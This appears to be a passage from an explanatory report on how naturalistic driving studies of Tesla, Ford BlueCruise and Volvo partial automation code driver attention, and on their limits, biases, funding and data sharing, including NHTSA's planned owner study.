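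Mueller and colleagues found similar patterns when they included epochs with some missing data. This is reassuring about the partly codable epochs, but it doesn't show where drivers were looking when dark glasses hid their eyes.

The Volvo researchers also excluded video that was too dark to code, so their data, like the MIT vigilance study's, include little night driving. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at night.

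Coders can also misread video that is clear enough to use. In the Volvo trials, one driver in group C repeatedly drove for more than 20 seconds at over 55 mph with no hands on the wheel, even though lane centering was off. On closer inspection, researchers saw that this driver occasionally steered with a leg. They decided to count steering with a leg or knee as steering by hand, but coders often struggled to tell it from not steering at all, because they had only one image per second and dark clothes blended into the dark interior. The same driver accounted for most of the hands-off driving with ACC described above, so part of that figure may be leg steering.

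Mueller and colleagues counted drivers as hands on only if a hand was touching the wheel. A driver steering with a knee would therefore count as hands off in their study but as in control in the Volvo study. Coders could resolve many such cases by viewing more frames per second and comparing the video with the car's record of steering force.

Eye-tracking equipment can reduce the amount of missing glance data. Mueller and colleagues considered it impractical for their study, but *Field Data Collection with Consumer Available Driver Support Systems*, by Fincannon and Weaver, describes a government study that installs an infrared eye-tracking camera in each car, as well as conventional cameras. Infrared light lets the camera record the driver's face in the dark. Automatic tracking also needs checking. The camera in the Mercedes test cars correctly recognized more than 90% of looks at the touchscreen,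 but it stored no video, so researchers could not review doubtful glances.

Even perfect eye tracking would not show what a driver is thinking about. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues whose title describes "incorrect prediction despite eyes on threat and hands on wheel." A driver who expects the car to brake may watch the hazard and do nothing. Researchers can learn more about the driver's thinking by also measuring responses, such as how soon the driver covers the brake when traffic ahead slows. Someone who looks at the slowing traffic but never prepares to brake may be relying on the car.

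### Do people behave differently on camera?

Drivers who know they are being filmed may put their phones away at first and pick them up again once they forget about the cameras. In a study of automation, this would look like growing complacency. The jump in texting after the first week of the Utah trial, for example, may partly reflect drivers getting used to the cameras.

If drivers get used to the cameras, secondary tasks should become more common in manual driving too. This happened in Volvo groups A and C but not in group B. Among the Washington borrowers, high-risk tasks became more common only with the automation on, and getting used to the cameras would not explain that difference.

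Volunteers may be especially careful with the automation on because they know that the researchers are interested in the new system and have just spent an hour or more learning about its limits. The early restraint of Volvo groups A and B with Pilot Assist on could therefore partly reflect a wish to look responsible, as well as caution about an unfamiliar system.

The cameras did not prevent all misuse. The Tesla borrower with 12 lockouts had a camera pointed at their face throughout. But the people most likely to read a newspaper at the wheel may never agree to take part, and giving participants longer to get used to the cameras does not correct for that.

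Borrowers may also be more careful because the car is not theirs. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Daisy Research Study*, the recruitment page for the study that Fincannon and Weaver describe, asks owners to let technicians install recording equipment in their own cars. It promises that nobody can watch the recordings live, that the equipment will not alert researchers to anything it records, and that a federal certificate protects participants' privacy. These assurances may make people less guarded, although repeating them could also remind people that they are being filmed.

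Ford's logs of BlueCruise alerts would allow a more direct test of whether a video study's cameras change drivers' behavior. If drivers in the study triggered about as many alerts per mile as other owners of the same model on similar highways, the cameras would probably be having little effect. Following both groups over several months would also show whether any difference fades. No published study of partial automation seems to have made this comparison.

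### New cars and changing software

The cars in the Tesla reminder study ran 12 software versions, almost as many as there were drivers. Tesla sends updates over the air, and some affect Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues did not examine whether the updates changed drivers' behavior. If a car received an update in the middle of a loan, a difference in the driver's behavior between weeks 1 and 4 could be partly a response to the new version.

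Researchers may not know how an update has changed the cars they are studying. When Volvo dealers updated the cars in 2017, the paperwork confirmed the update but included little detail about it. A researcher learned on a test drive that the lane centering now dropped out less often. Volvo described the updates' purpose to the team in November 2023, more than four years after the last driver returned the car.

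Staggering the loans partly solves this problem. If one driver's first week coincides with another's fourth, and both cars run the same software version, researchers can compare a beginner with a more experienced user. This requires many more than 14 drivers, a log of each car's software version and the carmaker's description of each update.

Drivers who borrow a car for a study also have to learn the car and its automation at the same time. Mueller and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of learning, and they think their results describe new owners better than experienced ones.

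NHTSA's *Drivers' Knowledge/Correct Use of New Technology Features in Passenger Vehicles* (2022) describes a study designed to separate them better. The plan was to lend the same model of car to 180 people near Blacksburg, Virginia, who had little or no experience with partial automation, with 60 in each of three age groups (18 to 25, 35 to 55, and 70 and older). They would drive for two weeks with the automation unavailable, then for four weeks with it available. Drivers would therefore know the controls and have had two weeks to get used to the cameras before they could use the automation.

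The Texas Department of Transportation commented that four weeks might be too short to measure changes in behavior. NHTSA replied that it wanted to study the first weeks of use, when people are most likely to look for information about the system. A carmakers' association pointed out that the volunteers would get far more instruction than ordinary buyers. NHTSA agreed, but wanted to avoid counting simple misunderstandings as deliberate risk-taking.

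Like the Utah trial, the plan has no group that keeps driving without automation. If drivers take longer than two weeks to get used to a car, as the Utah results suggest, their growing familiarity would still affect their behavior after the automation became available. Giving some drivers the automation after two weeks and others after four would help separate its effect from that of familiarity.

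### Driving that nobody codes

Researchers who code only the seconds around alerts, takeovers or touchscreen use miss the rest of the trip. The Tesla reminder study covered only about an eighth of the time spent on Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine inattention over whole trips, and their sample contains only lapses that the car detected.

Random sampling avoids this bias, but it is a slow way to find rare behavior. Suppose a driver looks away for 20 seconds once every ten hours. A random 30-second epoch has about a 0.14% chance of including any part of that lapse. Researchers who coded 1,000 epochs would review more than eight hours of video and find only one or two lapses. They have good reason to look for events instead, but they cannot use those events to estimate how often drivers usually look away.

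The results also depend on which video is used for comparison. Cooper and colleagues describe a 2013 study of phone use in which Fitch and colleagues compared each episode with the 30 seconds just before the driver picked up the phone. The driver was the same, and the road and traffic were nearly the same. But drivers may pick up a phone because the road ahead has just become easier, so the two periods may still differ in how demanding the driving was.

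In a small study, researchers can code all the video. In the Volvo trials, analysts labeled every second of usable video from 650 highway trips. In larger studies, it is more practical to code a random sample to estimate ordinary behavior, add events to study rare lapses, and analyze the two separately. Automatic eye tracking could cover whole trips if people checked a random sample of its results.

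### What carmakers' logs leave out

Carmakers can count rare events across millions of trips, but their logs may not record the most important ones. The NTSB found that Ford's data programs do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. So Ford could have detailed data on a trip without knowing that it ended in a crash. For the San Antonio trip, the data the NTSB plotted from one program stop about five and a half minutes before the crash.

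The NTSB also found that carmakers can be slow to learn of crashes involving partial automation, and that they get their information from different sources and report different numbers of crashes to NHTSA. A company whose cars automatically report airbag deployments will tend to know about more crashes than one that relies on complaints or news stories. Its system could then look more dangerous simply because its records are better. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's crash data are probably incomplete, and that without a federal rule on what cars must record, police, investigators and carmakers may lack vital information.

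Fleet logs can include glance data. Ebel and colleagues got both glance data and a manual-driving baseline from Mercedes test cars, although they could use only 10,139 of 30,158 touchscreen sequences. To follow changes over time, a carmaker would also have to give each driver an anonymous code so that researchers could recognize the same person in later trips.

### Who pays for the research, and who can check it

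MIT collects its recordings through the Advanced Vehicle Technology Consortium, whose members include carmakers, parts suppliers, insurers and consumer organizations. Auto insurers fund IIHS, which paid for the analysis of the Tesla reminders and contributed to the Volvo research. IIHS also rates how well carmakers' safeguards keep drivers attentive and uses this research to argue for stronger ones.

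Insurers benefit from fewer crashes, while carmakers want to sell the systems and may prefer lighter rules. Neither interest means that a result is wrong. The more practical problem is that readers usually cannot repeat the coding. Someone with only the published percentages would have had little chance of noticing the coding errors that the Volvo researchers found in their own data.

In the preprint on the Tesla reminders, the nine escalated alerts in week 4 have a reported average length of 15.36 seconds and a range of 1.33 to 16.63 seconds. These figures cannot all be correct, because if one alert lasted 1.33 seconds and the other eight lasted at most 16.63, the average could not exceed 14.93. The mistake is probably small and does not affect the main findings, but readers cannot tell which figure is wrong without the data.

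Videos of drivers' faces and records of routes from their homes are hard to publish safely. Researchers can more easily share coded glances without the video, one summary row per driver and trip, and the code for the statistical model. Ebel and colleagues posted summary statistics and additional model results online. According to NHTSA's *Human Factors Program Areas*, databases from the 100-Car study are available for public use through Virginia Tech. But that study predates partial automation, and there seems to be no comparable public collection of recordings from cars with these systems yet.

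### NHTSA's study of owners

The study that Fincannon and Weaver describe is meant to provide one. NHTSA sponsors it, and Virginia Tech runs it under an $8.3 million contract from September 2022, according to Federal Compass, a website that compiles government contracts. The plan calls for 144 owners, 48 each around Washington, D.C., Denver and Seattle. They drive six models: the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Honda CR-V, Kia Sportage, Subaru Outback, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Corolla Cross. All owners take part for six months, and some continue for another twelve. They fill in questionnaires at the start, after six months and after eighteen.

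The choice of cars would fill two gaps in the published research, on ordinary use of Full Self-Driving and of BlueCruise. The Teslas must have Full Self-Driving, and the researchers are recruiting Ford owners whose cars have the equipment that BlueCruise needs. The Fords are the same model as the cars in both fatal BlueCruise crashes.

With 24 owners of each model, differences between brands will still be uncertain. In the earlier example, where the effect of automation varied between drivers by 8 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points for one model and 1.3 for all 144 drivers. Researchers can therefore expect to learn much more about partial automation in general than about which company's system keeps drivers more attentive.

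The study also starts too late to observe how most of these people learned to use the automation, and it doesn't assign any days of driving without it. Drivers will still choose to use the automation on easier roads, and carmakers may update the software several times in eighteen months. The team offers the extension only to participants who meet the study's needs. If those are the people who use the automation most, comparing everyone's first months with the remaining drivers' last months would be misleading. Researchers would need to compare the same people at both times.

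According to Fincannon and Weaver's undated slides, data collection had started in all three areas, and the team was still working out how to protect personal and commercially sensitive information and where to host the data. The AAA Foundation's planned analysis of more than 230 Virginia Tech drivers, also followed for up to 18 months, may use the same recordings. New recruits who replaced people leaving after six months could explain the higher number. NHTSA does not appear to have published results or opened the data to other researchers yet.

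NHTSA (2025) has proposed a study of how up to 264 people use partial automation with a driver monitoring system. Some would drive on public roads, and others would take part in focus groups.
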